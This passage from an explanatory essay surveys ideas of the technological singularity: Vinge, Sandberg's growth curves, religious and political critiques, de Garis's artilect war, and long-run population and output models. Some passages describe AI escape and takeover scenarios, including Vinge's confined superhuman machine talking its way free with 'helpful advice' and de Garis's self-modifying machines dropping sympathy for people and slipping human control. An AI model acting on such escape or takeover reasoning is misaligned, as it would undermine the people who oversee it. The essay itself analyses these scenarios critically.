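The last two do not require an independent AI. Vinge used the term *intelligence amplification* for using computers and networks to extend human abilities. He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because nature has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He estimated that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it.

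Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he could not conclude that it was. It might create a sinister elite, and people have inherited a deadly competitiveness that a mind built from scratch might lack. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a talk, still describes technology that lets people "create (or become)" creatures with superhuman abilities. In a passage quoted by CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences, Kurzweil says the core of his definition of the singularity is people merging with the superintelligence they create. If that happened, the future might be incomprehensible only to people who had not merged.

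Vinge expected rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected a comparable jump from machines that could run such mental experiments at much higher speeds. The analogy makes a jump easier to imagine, but it does not show that each new mind could design a better one.

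He also wrote that if the singularity were approaching, machines would take over increasingly skilled jobs and radical ideas would take less time to become commonplace. He thought that time had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

Vinge expected that, without a singularity, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up. The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar is still rising. One sign that Vinge was wrong is therefore absent, but hardware could keep improving without any machine becoming better at design than people.

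### Can people predict a smarter mind?

In a 1995 *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind this claim using the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot always predict them. By the same reasoning, people would have to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to know what it would do.

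This is a good argument that we can't predict a stronger player's moves, but it doesn't work well for the result. A beginner playing Deep Blue can be very confident of losing without knowing how the game will go, because the beginner knows that Deep Blue plays to win, that it is much stronger, and that neither side can break the rules.

Vinge made a prediction of this kind himself. He was confident that a confined superhuman machine would escape, though he did not know how. Eric Drexler, who wrote about the limits of technology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically or bind them with strict rules and still use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and would sooner or later offer some "helpful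 advice" that led to freedom.

The chess example also shows when such predictions fail. Everyone knows a chess program's goal, but people may not know a superintelligence's goals. They could then predict only that it would probably achieve them, not whether a family would have a home or enough to eat. Predicting outcomes therefore depends more on knowing the machine's goals than on matching its intelligence. Its builders might know its goals if they had chosen them successfully. Even if nobody knew them, some limits would remain. For example, a superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light if the present laws of physics are right.

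How much people could understand also depends on the kind of superhuman mind. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, which is close to Bostrom's speed superintelligence. People might understand each of its ideas given enough time. "Strong superhumanity" means a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life, and he thought a strongly superhuman mind could differ from a human one just as deeply. The argument from unpredictability applies mainly to strong superhumanity.

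Vinge still made some predictions about the future after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also compared the singularity to an avalanche that people can influence by choosing how it starts, although he warned that the right choice might not be obvious. If the future were completely unpredictable, people would have no reason to prefer one way of starting it over another. His position makes more sense if "unknowable" means that people can predict some broad results but not most details.

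### One sense without the others

An intelligence explosion might level off before it produced a superintelligence. Sandberg described a *logistic* curve for knowledge, which grows almost exponentially at first and then approaches a ceiling:

X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t)

Here X(t) is the amount of knowledge at time t, X′(t) is how fast it is growing, r is a constant, and K is the most that anyone could ever know. If K is 100, knowledge grows about ten times more slowly, relative to its current amount, at X = 90 than at X = 1. Sandberg's equation concerns knowledge, but machines' abilities might follow a similar curve if each improvement became harder to find. Machines could then design better machines for several generations, as Good expected, but stop improving when they were only slightly more capable than the ablest people. With a much higher limit, the same process would lead to superintelligence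 before it slowed down. Physics probably sets some limit, but not necessarily a low one. Sandberg calculated that a one-kilogram object one metre in size could in principle store about 10^43 bits of information.

Change can also accelerate without superintelligence. Human brains alone produced the acceleration that Yudkowsky described over the last 5,000 years, and it could continue if there were more researchers, or if they had better education and tools. This might count as a singularity for someone who defines the term as accelerating change, but not for Vinge, who thought that change without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches.

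Superintelligence could arrive without acceleration. Sandberg called this a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. Suppose people range from 90 to 110 on an imaginary scale and the best machine is at 10. If machines gain 2 points a year, they reach the human range after 40 years and take another 10 to cross it. People would live for a decade with machines of roughly human ability and might notice no sudden break. At 20 points a year, machines would cross the same range in one year.

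A takeover of this kind might still come as a surprise. Sandberg, following a sketch by Yudkowsky, suggested that people barely notice differences between levels of intelligence far below their own. A machine could improve steadily for decades while seeming equally stupid throughout, and then appear to leap ahead as it neared the human range. This would not be evidence of an intelligence explosion, because the machine's rate of improvement would not have changed.

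Prediction can fail without either superintelligence or rapid growth. Sandberg reviewed a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly adjust to each other. For some supply and demand curves the results are chaotic, meaning that small errors in the forecaster's starting data grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the quantity itself after about ten steps. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten more steps. In this model the prediction horizon comes from the way the market works, even if the traders are no cleverer than the forecaster.

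The relation between superintelligence and the singularity depends on the definition of the singularity. On Vinge's definition, the singularity requires superhuman intelligence. If the singularity is accelerating change, superintelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If it is an intelligence explosion, the process would produce superintelligence if it went far enough, but people or machines might also reach that level slowly by other routes. A company could even build a superintelligence, test it and never switch it on again, in which case very little else would happen.

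### Is the singularity a religious or political story?

Some scholars see the singularity as an old religious story in a new form. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) finds that popular books on robotics and AI share three main elements with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In the religious writing, believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people are frustrated by the limits of their bodies, look forward to a virtual world, and expect to become immortal by copying their minds into machines. Geraci's examples include Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci and Robinson add a fourth element, the belief that mind and body are as separate as software and hardware. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) finds the same dream among these writers' present-day successors.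 The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, calls the movement "a kind of secular religion".

The religious comparison fits Kurzweil well but Vinge only partly. Vinge did discuss immortality, and he ended his essay with a remark by the physicist Freeman Dyson about God. But he also thought that humanity could become physically extinct, and that there might be worse outcomes. Good's 1965 argument does not depend on purified bodies or a virtual heaven. The comparison is therefore mostly a criticism of the promise of salvation, and someone could reject that promise while still expecting an intelligence explosion.

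Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, also suggests that the parallels make the predictions less likely to be true, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. This is a reasonable but weak ground for suspicion, because if the world had ended as prophesied, nobody would have been left to record it. More importantly, as Geraci acknowledges, Kurzweil and Moravec appeal to technical achievements, which others can check.

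An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began in a very small, dense state. Some physicists distrusted his theory because it reminded them of Genesis, but astronomers eventually found evidence for it. Still, an attractive story can lead people to accept thin evidence, so its appeal is a good reason to check the evidence more carefully. Yudkowsky complained that people who dismiss the singularity as "geek religion" often haven't understood any of the three schools. This may be true of casual critics, but Geraci's criticism rests on a close reading of the books.

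The political criticism concerns how people use the idea today. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in Noema magazine in December 2025, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence less a warning about machines than "a strategy for power". He argues that AI companies warn of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology that might cause it, and that presenting themselves as the only responsible guardians helps them attract investment and avoid democratic control. Meanwhile, he says, governments pay less attention to people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

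Since at least the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan notes that such a date is close enough to justify investment but too far off to hold anyone to account, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates. His account of regulation is less convincing. He says the story favours minimal regulation, but he also complains that an American executive order placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, who are the people telling the story. President Trump had revoked that order by the time the essay appeared. O'Sullivan also cites Ulam to credit von Neumann with the idea of machines improving their own design, but that idea is not in Ulam's recollection.

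The main difficulty is that a claim can be true even if it benefits the people who make it. A locksmith profits from warning customers about burglars, but the customers should check the crime figures rather than assume there are none. O'Sullivan partly accepts this. He does not deny that superintelligence is worth engaging with as a concept, and he grants that abstract work on it clarified questions of control and long-term risk.

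O'Sullivan and Vinge disagree most directly about whether people have a choice. Vinge argued that the singularity will happen if it can, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Some executives say much the same. O'Sullivan replies that technology, unlike a natural force, depends on particular decisions, investments and data centres, and that a prediction can come true partly because it attracted investment. Both may be partly right, since competition makes stopping difficult but not impossible. But if O'Sullivan is right that predictions attract investment, belief in the singularity makes it more likely, and forecasters cannot treat their forecasts as separate from the events they describe.

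## What did de Garis mean by an artilect?

An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine with mental capacities vastly above the human level. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis was using the word by 1989, and he later predicted that disagreement over whether to build such machines would lead to a war that killed billions. Unlike Vinge, who thought competition would leave humanity no real choice about the singularity, de Garis expected people to see the choice coming and fight over it.

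### From ultraintelligent machine to "godlike" machine

De Garis described his career in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005. Born in Sydney in 1947, he studied mathematics and physics, worked in the European computer industry, and returned to university at 40 for a doctorate in AI. In the 1990s he worked in Japan on an artificial brain. He wanted to evolve its circuits rather than design them. In his early experiments, a program generated about a hundred random neural networks, measured how far each could make a pair of simulated legs walk, and filled the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. In 1993 he announced that he would build a brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. In 2001 he had a special computer that could handle about 75 million, but he did not have a brain to show journalists.

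"Artilect" began as another name for Good's ultraintelligent machine. In his 1989 article, de Garis expected that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would learn to use them in brain-like ways.

De Garis soon narrowed the definition in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He accepted that people would build intelligent machines that remained totally obedient, but he did not count these as artilects. An artilect in his sense is clever enough to experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that work, and people cannot foresee the results. Good had assumed an ultraintelligent machine would be docile when he called it the last invention people need to make. De Garis excluded docile machines from his definition, so part of the danger follows from the definition itself. He did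 not show that every machine clever enough to change itself in this way would have to do so.

De Garis gave a reason to worry about machines that modify themselves. A machine needs some standard for judging changes to itself, but if it changes that standard too, it has no higher one by which to judge the result. De Garis suggested that survival might then be the only test left, as it is in biology. Machines that evolved under this test might lose any sympathy for people that their builders had given them, and decide to remove humans for using up scarce materials.

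By 2001 de Garis was using "artilect" as shorthand for a "godlike massively intelligent machine". *The Artilect War* (2008), a conference paper with the same title as his book, puts an artilect's mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level". He did not always use the word this way, and the 2001 draft also calls household robots early artilects. The ratio distinguishes the artilect from Good's machine, and it comes from a short calculation.

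### The calculation

De Garis counted *bit flips*, changes of one binary digit from 0 to 1 or back. He estimated the brain's maximum at about 10^16 bit flips a second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections per neuron and a maximum of about 10 bits a second per connection.

De Garis based his estimate of the machine's speed on Moore's law. If components kept shrinking at the usual rate, by about 2020 a computer would store each bit on a single atom, and a hand-held object would hold about 10^24 bits. He assumed that an atom could switch in a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), which gives 10^24 × 10^15 = 10^39 bit flips a second, the figure in the 2001 draft. In 2008 he rounded this up to roughly 10^40, making the machine 10^24 times faster than the brain. Without the rounding, the ratio is 10^23.

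| | Parts | Flips per part per second | Total flips per second | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^16 | 1 |
| Hand-held machine | 10^24 atoms | 10^15 | 10^39 (10^40 in the 2008 paper) | 10^23 (10^24) |
| Asteroid-sized machine, 2001 draft | 10^40 atoms | 10^15 | 10^55 | 10^39 |
| Asteroid-sized machine, 2008 paper | Not given | Not given | 10^52 | 10^36 |

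The estimate for the brain hardly affects the conclusion. De Garis put the number of neurons at about a trillion in 1990, tens of billions in 2001 and a hundred billion in 2008, but even a hundredfold difference is small next to 10^24. The assumptions about the machine matter much more, especially that it would not overheat.

An ordinary computer produces heat partly because it destroys information. For example, an AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a computer, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, nobody can tell whether the inputs were 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. In the 1960s Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature. A hand-held machine that erased 10^39 bits a second would give off about 3 × 10^18 watts, more than fifteen times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so de Garis was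 right that it would explode.

His solution was *reversible computing*. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and anyone who knows the outputs can work out the inputs. The computer calculates an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting state without erasing the steps in between. De Garis concluded that such a computer would produce almost no heat and could therefore be any size. In theory, however, a reversible computer's heat approaches zero only as it runs more and more slowly, and he assumed that every atom would switch at full speed.

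An artilect's size would also limit how quickly its parts could communicate. An asteroid with 10^40 atoms would be roughly six kilometres across. Light takes about 20 microseconds to travel that far, and in that time each atom could flip twenty billion times. Because signals between opposite sides would be so much slower than the atoms' own operations, the machine might resemble a large society of minds more than a single very fast one.

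The prediction for 2020 was wrong. An ordinary portable drive bought that year held a few terabytes, or somewhat more than 10^13 bits, which is tens of billions of times less than 10^24. If storage doubled every two years from then on, closing the gap would take about another 70 years. One bit per atom may still be possible, but the trend de Garis relied on would not produce his hand-held machine until around 2090, even if it lasted that long.

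### Why bit flips are not intelligence

Colleagues objected that a computer that only counts can flip an enormous number of bits without being intelligent. De Garis replied that he was open to this objection and that they might be right. But he thought science would eventually understand how nature builds a brain, because human beings prove that matter can be intelligent. In 2008 he added that the best supercomputers had nearly reached his figure for the brain, yet were far from intelligent by human standards. He thought that knowledge from neuroscience was missing.

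This concession damages his argument more than he acknowledged. If a machine can match the brain's bit flips without matching its intelligence, then a machine with 10^24 times as many bit flips could also be unintelligent. The existence of people shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that intelligence trillions of times greater is.

De Garis hoped that an "intelligence theory" would show how to get beyond the human level. Scientists would find features of the brain that go with a high IQ, such as more connections per neuron in certain regions. They would plot IQ against these features and extend the line, and engineers would then build brains with more of them. However, human brains differ far less from each other than from an artilect, so the line would have to extend far beyond the data.

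His own work shows that a computer can have a large capacity without being intelligent. The computer he had in 2001 could handle tens of millions of artificial neurons, but the small circuits his team evolved for it did not always do what the team wanted, and some failed to evolve at all. He wished for a theory of how to improve them.

Other figures in the 2001 draft lead to a much lower ratio. De Garis supposed that an accurate simulation of one neuron might need a trillion bits, though he thought this might be too many. With 10^10 neurons in a brain, an asteroid of 10^40 bits could hold 10^18 simulated brains. He also estimated that electronic signals would allow thought a million times faster than ours. Multiplying the number of brains by this speed gives the asteroid 10^24 times the thinking power of one human brain, whereas comparing bit flips gives 10^39. The second figure is 10^15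 times larger because a simulation uses most of its bit flips on the inner workings of each neuron.

De Garis went even further by estimating how fast an artilect could produce knowledge. He supposed that ten billion people take ten years to double human knowledge, and calculated that their brains flip about 10^35 bits in that time. An artilect that flipped 10^55 bits a second could then produce 10^20 times the whole of human knowledge every second. The calculation counts all brain activity as research, even during sleep, and ignores the time researchers spend waiting for results.

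De Garis thought even these numbers were too small, because artilects would be quantum computers. A register of N quantum bits can be in a combination of 2^N states, and he took this to mean that it could often do 2^N calculations in the time of one. But measuring the register gives only one result. A quantum computer is much faster only on problems for which someone has found a way to make the wrong answers cancel out, so 2^N is not a general measure of how much cleverer the machine would be.

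### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expected the prospect of artilects to divide humanity into three camps. *Cosmists* want to build them. *Terrans*, whom he called "Terras" in 1990, want to forbid them. *Cyborgs* want to become artilects themselves by adding artificial components to their brains.

The main Cosmist argument is that immortal artilects could explore and understand the universe as people never will. People live for about 80 years on one small planet, while the universe is billions of years old and has about a trillion trillion stars. De Garis explained the appeal with a story about an alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago, when the only living things are bacteria, and alters them so that they can never evolve into anything more complex. Animals never appear, and neither do Einstein or Beethoven. He argued that if this would have been a tragedy, stopping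 at the human level would be one too.

The story is a reminder that the most intelligent species of the day may not be the most valuable one possible. But people, unlike bacteria, have hopes for their future and their descendants, so replacing people would destroy something that replacing bacteria did not. The argument from scale is weaker. De Garis's Cosmists say that humanity's survival does not matter to the universe, but neither would the existence of artilects.

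De Garis also called Cosmism a "scientist's religion" that offers awe and a purpose in life without miracles. This sounds like the pattern Geraci found in Kurzweil and Moravec, but it lacks the promise of salvation, since Cosmists accept that the gods they build may exterminate them.

The other Cosmist arguments are closer to predictions. People are curious by nature and will want to build artilects. Artificial brains will become the world's largest industry, and its leaders will resist any attempt to stop it. Neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry will be able to let the other country get ahead. If these claims are true, someone will probably build artilects, but it doesn't follow that anyone should.

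Terrans fear that artilects might come to see people as pests and kill them as casually as people swat mosquitoes. De Garis thought nobody could rule this out, because artilects would be too complex to design by hand and engineers would have to evolve them. Engineers who evolve a circuit select it for what it does, often without understanding how it works, so they cannot be sure what it will do in a new situation. Factory tests would not solve the problem, since a machine of human ability or above could be dangerous during the test. Terrans also complain that Cosmists are gambling with everyone's lives. Even if the Cosmists experimented on a distant planet, the artilects could come back.

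This argument has held up better than the arithmetic. Today's developers usually adjust a network's connections by a different method, but they also produce complex circuits that nobody designed by hand. The Terrans' conclusion, that artilects are unacceptable unless the risk is zero, is harder to defend, because hardly any important technology meets that standard. De Garis's remark that nobody could calculate the risk gives them a better argument, because if nobody could, Cosmists have no good grounds for calling it small.

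Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by having everyone become an artilect, which would leave no humans to feel threatened. De Garis thought this was naive because people would not all change at the same rate. He calculated that a few cubic centimetres of artilect material would process about 10^23 times as much as the brain around it. A mother who added even a grain of it to her baby's brain would, in his view, have "killed" the baby and produced an "artilect in human disguise".

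Here de Garis again confuses processing with something more important, this time a person's identity. An implant that spent all day multiplying random numbers could do nearly all the processing in someone's head without changing that person's character. Whether a Cyborg was still the same person would depend on what the implant did and how much it controlled the person's thoughts and actions. He may still be right about how Terrans would react, because people can fear a neighbour's implant without knowing what it does.

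### The predicted war

In the 2001 draft, the trouble starts with household robots and talking computers that improve every year. Their owners joke about them at first, then begin to ask how clever the machines will get. Extremists sabotage factories and assassinate the heads of companies. Then something goes badly wrong, which might be a robot poisoning its owners' drinks or soldier robots getting out of control. Governments respond by banning any further increase in machine intelligence. A few hundred Cosmists move to an asteroid, perhaps disguised as a mining company, and secretly build artilects and weapons there until the Terrans find out.

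De Garis had been telling a similar story for some years. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised a *Wired* interview in which de Garis described Cosmists fleeing into space with Terrans in pursuit. Finney noted that Moravec also expected an escape from Earth, but with a period of stability afterwards. In the 2008 paper, the war begins on Earth. The Terrans seize control of a world government and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, but the Cosmists have expected this and are armed. De Garis offered the asteroid story only as a sample scenario. He was much more confident that the result would be "gigadeath", his term for billions of deaths.

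De Garis estimated the number of deaths in the artilect war by extending a graph of deaths in earlier wars. He plotted 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and continued the curve to billions. From 1815 to 1945 the toll rose by a factor of 50 to 100. If it kept rising at the same rate, a major war in 2090 would kill between about 4 billion and 17 billion people. The higher figure is about twice the present population of the world.

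Three wars are too few to establish a trend, especially when the forecaster has picked three of the largest. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The graph also can't show whether there will be another world war, or what it would be about. At most it suggests how deadly such a war might be, and nuclear weapons are a better reason to think it could kill billions.

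If the estimate is right, it weakens the case for a first strike. Terrans are prepared to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. But if the Cosmists fight back and billions die anyway, the attack makes sense only as a way to prevent complete extinction. De Garis recognized this. He wrote that humanity would be killing itself off, or almost, to avoid the risk of artilects doing it, and that he had tried hard to find a way out and failed.

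De Garis was gloomy partly because of the votes he held at the end of his talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did. He wondered whether people were new to the subject and voting almost at random. He began to describe the horrors more vividly, but the yes vote stayed close to half.

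These votes are weak evidence. De Garis did not report how many people took part, and people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public. Most of the people he asked were, like him, torn between the two sides. He thought an even split would make the war more bitter, but it might make war less likely, since people who find both sides persuasive may be unwilling to kill for either. He also believed that most people would side with the Terrans once the danger was real, which suggests that he did not entirely trust the votes.

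De Garis wrote, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist", and admitted that he had chosen the camps' names to favour that side. But he described himself as publicly Terran, because he wanted to warn people while they could still stop the Cosmists. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and the thought that history might call him the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. He continued his research because he expected near-human AI to take decades and thought that less intelligent robots would do much good in the meantime. When he tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, Singer replied that he wasn't sure where to place him between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

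### How an artilect differs from a superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence concern performance, whereas de Garis started from hardware, with the most computing he thought physics would allow in an object of a given size. A machine might therefore meet Bostrom's definition with only a tiny fraction of an artilect's processing power. It might also be obedient, which would rule it out as an artilect in the 1990 sense.

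The two concepts also differ in how easily researchers can test for them. Researchers can give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results, but they can't test whether a machine is a trillion trillion times more intelligent than a person, because nobody has a unit of intelligence. Such a ratio would be impossible on Legg and Hutter's scale, where no agent can score above 1. Even a perfect agent could score only about a thousand times more than a person who mastered a single 10-bit environment and failed in all the others.

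The arithmetic does support the more modest conclusion that the brain is probably nowhere near the physical limit for computing. Even if de Garis's hand-held machine were a trillion times slower than he thought, it would still flip 10^27 bits a second, a hundred billion times his figure for the brain. So a shortage of atoms is unlikely to stop machines at the human level, but they could still stop there, or improve very slowly, if nobody knew how to turn the extra computing power into intelligence.

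### Why the war needs a slow approach

The 2008 paper describes a gradual route to artilects. Molecule-sized robots help scientists understand the brain, engineers copy what the scientists learn, and companies sell products that become "smarter every year". People do the research throughout, and the paper does not describe machines that design better machines.

De Garis had already written in 1990 that the smarter a machine became, the better and faster it could redesign itself, so it might reach a "take-off point" after which people would seem like mice to it. In the 2001 draft, an artilect tries out changes on parts of itself and keeps the successful ones, and its intelligence could increase "astronomically every second". This is a version of Good's intelligence explosion that relies on trial and error.

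In the draft, de Garis also discussed the singularity, by which he meant a sudden takeoff of this kind. He thought one would probably happen eventually, but not in the next 50 years or so. Machines would first have to reach the human level, which he believed required understanding the brain. Since the brain is a jumble of parts that evolution has added over a very long time, he expected neuroscientists to work it out piece by piece over many decades, while engineers put each new piece into their machines. He called this an assumption and admitted he might be wrong. If a few of the pieces were enough, artilects could escape human control within seconds, and the debate about building them would become "irrelevant".

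De Garis's predicted war seems to depend on a slow and visible approach to superintelligence. People need years to notice that their machines are improving, form political parties, argue about a ban and prepare for war. For much of this time, the machines must be clever enough to frighten people but not clever enough to take over. An accident with a robot can lead to a ban only if people are still able to enforce one. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans have a limited time to strike first, after they become alarmed and before the artilects and Cyborgs can easily defeat them. A takeoff lasting months would leave them very little time, and one lasting days would leave them none. The result might still be a catastrophe, but it would not be a long war between two human movements.

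Extremely slow progress might prevent the war too. De Garis observed that people adapt to a constant threat and grow tired of warnings. His scenario requires machines to improve fast enough to alarm people but slowly enough for them to organise.

A rapid takeoff could still lead to his war if Terrans expected one and attacked long before any machine reached the human level, because they thought waiting was too dangerous. De Garis thought that uncertainty about the singularity would strengthen the Terran case. However, to launch such an early attack, Terran leaders would have to persuade people to kill because of a forecast, without the alarming household robots that win over the public in his story.

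His main reason for expecting a slow approach has become weaker since 2001. He predicted, largely correctly, that talking computers, which he called "talkies", would improve steadily and become very popular. But developers built today's versions by training large neural networks on text, without first finding out how the brain produces speech. If developers can reach human-level AI in a similar way, they will not need the decades he allowed for neuroscience, and it could arrive much earlier than he expected. This alone would not speed up the next step, from human-level AI to superintelligence.

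## Does the long record of growth point to a singularity?

De Garis extended a trend in computer chips that had lasted a few decades. Other forecasters have used much longer records of population, economic output and inventions, some covering a million years or more. Several of their curves reach infinity on a date within a human lifetime, which would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

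### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows *exponentially* has a fixed doubling time. Savings that earn 1% a year double about every 70 years, whether the account holds ten pounds or ten million. The total eventually becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

In *hyperbolic* growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. One equation covers both kinds:

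dx/dt = a × x^(1+e)

Here x is the size, t is time, a is a positive constant, and e measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by x shows that the growth rate is a × x^e. If e is 0, the rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If e is greater than 0, the solution is:

x(t) = (x₀^(−e) − a × e × t)^(−1/e)

The starting size is x₀. The expression in the brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = x₀^(−e) / (a × e). Because of the negative power, x goes to infinity on that date. For example, suppose x starts at 1, a is 0.01, and e is either 0 or 1:

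| Years from the start | Exponential (e = 0) | Hyperbolic (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | Infinite |

Both quantities start by growing at 1% a year. The hyperbolic one takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a century.

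### The population formula of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their result, published in the journal *Science*, was:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. In the formula, the population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took the date as a sign that the three were joking, because it is a Friday the 13th. They gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

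The three researchers had a serious argument for the curve. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards. The researchers expected technology to keep everyone fed, and joked that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving.

In 1960, 66.87 years remained until the formula's end date. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and dividing 179 billion by 64 gives 2.8 billion people, close to the real figure of about 3 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, the formula gives about 27 billion, but the real population was 7.8 billion. For 7 October 2026, 37 days before the end date, it gives about 1.7 trillion.

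The formula worked well for decades after its publication. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, puts the break from the formula at around 2000.

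However, the growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since halved. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which was 1.7% in 1968, less than the actual rate, and should have reached 14% by 2020. The growth rate began to fall when it should have kept rising, but the total stayed close to the curve for another three decades, so checking only the total would not have revealed the change.

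Growth slowed because people had fewer children as incomes rose. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) reports that births per woman fell worldwide from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. He cites the explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. *End of the world in 2026?* argues that the formula was wrong because it ignored finite resources. Resource limits do not explain the slowdown, because fertility fell while most people were becoming richer and better fed.

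The curve depended on a loop in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas allowed more people to survive. The second half of the loop broke when greater wealth stopped leading to more children. The 24 estimates could not have shown this in advance, since nearly everyone had been poor for most of the period they covered. Refitting the curve only changes the predicted date. A doomsday date of about 2100 also fits the old data reasonably well, and when Roodman fitted his own model to population figures up to 2019, the median date was 2175.

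### Hanson's growth modes

Growth in economic output has slowed less than population growth, so later researchers used output instead. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson analysed estimates of world output spanning two million years. He divided history into "modes" of exponential growth, each with its own fixed doubling time, rather than fitting one accelerating curve.

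| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | Not comparable |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times faster |

Industry starts so late because Hanson's preferred model blends it gradually with farming. In his account, a new mode begins as a small sector that grows at its own fast rate and eventually dominates. He noted that the number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years in the 1750s, when the world economy took around a century to double. The real economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote.

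The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The model fit better partly because it had more numbers to adjust. To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by the same factor as an earlier one had. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) by 140 or 250 gives roughly 16 or 9 days. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson concludes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days within the next century.

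In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, excerpted by Econlib (2008), Hanson predicted a speed-up of 60 to 250 times and a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing the 15-year doubling time he mentions there by these factors would give three weeks to three months. His shorter range seems to be based on the six-year doubling time in his model.

This is a very precise forecast to base on two economic transitions, and the timing is even less certain. Hanson's dates for the next transition ranged from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on what he assumed would stay the same between growth modes. He also checked what his models would have predicted in 1900. His preferred model would have predicted that output would grow by a factor of 22 by 2000, and a simpler version would have predicted a factor of 35. Output actually grew by a factor of 37.

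Later data fit the preferred model less well. The model implies that industry and the older economy carried equal weight in 2020, in which case world output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by then. But according to Roodman, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. The industrial mode had therefore not reached the growth rate from which Hanson calculated the next mode.

### Roodman's explosion in 2047

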